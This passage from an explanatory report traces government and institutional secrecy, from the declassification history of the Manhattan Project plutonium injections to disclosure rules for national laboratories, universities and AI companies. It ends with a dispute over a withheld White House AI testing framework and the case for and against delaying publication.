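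There is little evidence of what the Chicago patients were told. In 1974 one of the investigators there recalled telling patients that the injection "was not necessarily for the benefit of the patients but might help other people". The committee called this misleading, since "not necessarily" suggests some chance of benefit. But it accepted that the Chicago patients had been told something, and could not say the same of the plutonium patients at Rochester, New York. The Chicago doctors used the highest doses and chose people who were already dying, so that none would live long enough to develop cancer from the plutonium. At least two of the three patients died within a year.

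The committee could not determine whether the plutonium had physically harmed anyone. It found that the results still helped to protect nuclear workers, but it judged the experiments unethical. It thought secrecy might have justified withholding the name of the substance, but not using people without their knowledge.

The government's later decisions are better documented. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, formerly the Manhattan District's deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a Chicago report on two of the patients because it revealed nothing beyond what the rules already allowed. Two months later an official of the new Atomic Energy Commission called the report the "most dangerous" of the documents under review. The official thought the patients had probably consented but had seen no paperwork showing it, and feared a "devastating lawsuit" and the publicity that would follow.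 The commission reclassified the report in March 1947.

That July, Argonne's declassification officer tried again to have the report released. ACHRE found that the directors of the laboratory's biology and health divisions, one of whom had helped write the report, thought its release would not harm the national interest. The commission still refused because the experiment had used human subjects without any medical benefit to them. By then the University of Chicago managed Argonne, but its scientists had no power to publish their own findings.

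In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission began to require that experiments offer patients some hope of benefit and that patients give informed consent. It would declassify earlier experiments only if they had met these standards, so the worst ones stayed secret.

A fuller study of the injections, completed in 1950, became the basis for widely used safety procedures, but the public could not see it until 1971. That year Patricia Durbin, a radiation biologist, persuaded officials to downgrade it to "Official Use Only", which let them release it on request. When the commission followed up on surviving patients in 1973, it hid its purpose from two of them and misled relatives of others who had died.

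In 1986 Representative Edward Markey published a congressional staff report that described the injections and many other radiation experiments. It attracted little lasting attention. In 1993 the reporter Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients in the *Albuquerque Tribune*. The outcry led to Clinton's committee, which produced a full account about 50 years after the first injections.

### Records at contractors and laboratories

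Federal records law applies to agencies, but much of the government's research takes place elsewhere. Sekera and Agostino (2017) argue in *Freedom of Information Act (In)Applicability to Government Contractors* that the law in effect exempts private contractors doing the government's work, but this overstates the exemption for the national laboratories. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), if a contract makes a laboratory's records government property, the Department of Energy will release those that are not exempt, even if the laboratory still holds them. Records that have commercial value, or that the contractor claims are legally privileged, are available only if the department itself has them.

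The standard clause for laboratory managers, *Access to and ownership of records* (2024), makes most research records government property. The contractor keeps its personnel, legal and most purchasing records, its internal governance papers, and its correspondence with its corporate headquarters. Someone who requests records about an experiment at Argonne might therefore get the results but not the managing company's letters about it to the University of Chicago, which could show how closely the university oversees the laboratory.

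Cooperative research agreements have their own protection from disclosure. The U.S. Code forbids a laboratory to disclose trade secrets it receives from a partner. An agency can exempt commercially valuable results of the joint work from FOIA for up to five years. In 2021 Congress allowed as much as 30 years for technology that needs longer to reach the market, such as nuclear technology. The agency must keep a record of all its agreements, but the law does not require it to publish them.

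Records of grant-funded research are harder to obtain. FOIA generally does not cover records that remain under a university's control, according to eCFR's *Restrictions on public access to records*. In the leading case, *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that raw data from a federally funded study of diabetes treatments were not agency records because the agency had never used its right to obtain them. A court later refused to order officials to use such a right because that would in effect make them create an agency record, according to the Department of Justice's summary, *Beveridge Diamond PC v. HHS* (2015). Since 1999 the public has been able to request data behind published, federally funded findings if an agency relied on them for a rule or other action with the force of law.

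### Public and private universities

State records laws cover public universities. Michigan's law gives the university five business days to answer a request, or 15 with an extension. A local advocate used records requests to learn about the Los Alamos center. A separate state law lets public universities withhold trade secrets that companies supply for research.

These laws generally do not apply to private universities, such as Chicago, MIT and Stanford. Private universities must make public their annual tax returns, which show their finances and their leaders' pay but few details of research. If a private university has an agreement with a public university or a federal agency, an outsider may still be able to get the agreement from that partner.

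Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires both kinds of university to report gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a calendar year from one foreign source. Reports are due on January 31 and July 31, and the Education Department posts much of the information on a public website, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Government Launches New Section 117 Foreign Gift and Contract Reporting Portal* (2026).

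Universities reported more than $5.2 billion in foreign funding for 2025, from over 8,300 transactions. Carnegie Mellon and MIT each reported nearly $1 billion, according to Newsmax's *Colleges' Foreign Funding Raises Security Questions* (2026). Between late February and mid-December 2025, universities also reported more than $2 billion after the deadlines. Some of this may have come from earlier years, so the figures don't establish what share of the 2025 money was reported late. An Education Department official put the noncompliance rate at about 35%, according to IANS's *Trump administration tightens scrutiny of foreign funds to universities*.

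The main dispute is over whether to publish the names of foreign funders. The law requires universities to disclose only the country of a foreign source that is not a government, according to Quinn (2026), in *The Legal Battle to Reveal Universities’ Foreign Funders*. The first Trump administration began collecting names and addresses too. The Education Department told universities for years that it would not release them, but on July 6, 2026, it announced that it would. It argued that the statute required publication and that the public needed to see who was paying for research on sensitive technologies, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Department Of Education To Publish Foreign Source Names* (2026).

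The department published 92 names on July 15. The Association of American Universities sued on October 1, and a judge temporarily barred the department from publishing other names that the association's members had reported. The order was due to expire on October 29 unless the court extended it, according to the National Law Review's *Section 117 Enforcement for Colleges and Universities*. If Quinn's account of the law is right, the department has a better argument about the public interest than about what the statute requires.

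The rule requires a university to report $250,000 from a British chipmaker, but no federal law requires it to report even millions of dollars from an American company such as OpenAI. Foreign governments raise distinct security concerns, but domestic sponsors can also influence research.

### What AI companies must publish

Until recently, AI companies could decide what to disclose about safety. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets minimum requirements. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and update it at least once a year. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and describes how much outside evaluators were involved.

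The developer can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. METR checked Anthropic's redactions under a similar arrangement, but the law does not require an independent check.

Other information goes only to the state. Companies must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also regularly send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will get only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. The definition of an incident is also so narrow that a company would not have to report the theft of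 a model's weights if nobody died or was injured as a result.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the data they used to train a general-purpose model, including major public datasets and the most heavily used websites. This applies to models released since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Companies must also give European regulators technical documents on request and, for the most powerful models, assess serious risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay", but most of this information stays confidential.

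Both laws give officials much more information than they give the public. California's law is more useful for judging a company's safety plans, while the European law is more useful for finding out what went into a model. Neither requires a company to let a university researcher test its claims.

### The AI testing framework nobody can read

The federal government has become more secretive about AI testing. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. On their instructions, CAISI had already taken down its May announcement of agreements with three more companies.

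Officials finished the order's voluntary framework for reviewing models by the beginning of August and briefed a handful of companies on it, but told them the government would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. Neither the government nor the companies have to release a review's results or even say that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

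Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 and sued on September 1. It wanted the rules, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

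The administration then refused to produce the key documents, despite its September agreement with the nonprofit, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November. In a letter of October 30, it withheld all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

| Withheld records | Pages | Main grounds |
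|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations or legal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | Internal deliberations or legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

Some of these grounds are stronger than others. Spies could use a list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking tool to choose targets, but the government's stated reason for withholding the names was that they came from confidential customer lists. The exemption for internal deliberations mainly protects advice and drafts, so it applies better to the draft order than to a finished framework already in use.

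The national security exemption covers only properly classified information. But in September a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy by arguing that the government did not have to "broadcast" everything unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. If the framework contains both classified and unclassified material, the government would normally have to release the unclassified parts unless another exemption covered them. According to the letter, the government could not reasonably separate out anything for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November.

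### Who must tell whom

The main legal duties are listed below. Nearly all have exemptions, and universities and companies often publish more than the law requires.

| Party | What it must disclose | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public university | Records covered by state law | Anyone who asks | In Michigan, a response in 5 to 15 business days |
| Public or private university | Foreign gifts and contracts of $250,000 or more a year from one source | Education Department, which publishes much of the information | January 31 and July 31 |
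| Private university | Annual tax return | Tax authorities and the public | Every year |
| National laboratory | Records the government owns | Anyone who asks the Department of Energy | A response in 20 working days, often longer in practice |
| National laboratory | Proposed cooperative research agreements | Its sponsoring agency | Before signing, unless the agency waives review |
| Federal agency | Records it holds | Anyone who asks | A response in 20 working days, often longer in practice |
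| Large AI company | Safety plan and reports on new models | The public, under California law | Plan updated yearly; report by the time of release |
| Large AI company | Critical safety incidents | California's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger |
| AI company selling in Europe | Summary of training data | The public | When the model goes on the market |

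### When delay is justified

The best case for delay is that some information is far more useful to an enemy than to a voter. Publishing the design of the bomb in 1945 would have helped other countries build one without adding much to the debate over whether to use it. The same applies to publishing a test that shows exactly how an AI model broke into a network. The danger of publishing can also fall over time, because engineers can fix the network and rivals may discover the physics themselves.

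This argument supports hiding particular facts more than hiding a whole program. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepts that the government may need to classify its test for AI models. But he told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), "There is no good reason to hide how the program works". Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* similarly argues for publishing the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging it. The definition seems safe to release, but detailed criteria could let a company tune its model to pass, so officials might reasonably withhold some of them.

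There is also good evidence that officials classify too much. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said in 2004 that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. His estimate was one person's impression of files mostly about terrorism, and the share may be lower for weapons research. During the campus disputes around 1970, though, defense officials declassified some university contracts without changing the work.

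The plutonium reports are an extreme case, and investigators found them because they were looking for wrongdoing. Still, the people who knew the science best told the commission in 1946 and 1947 that releasing the Chicago report would do no harm, and the commission overruled them because it feared a lawsuit. Obama's 2009 order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. Outsiders can rarely enforce that rule, because they usually need to read a document to prove that it is merely embarrassing.
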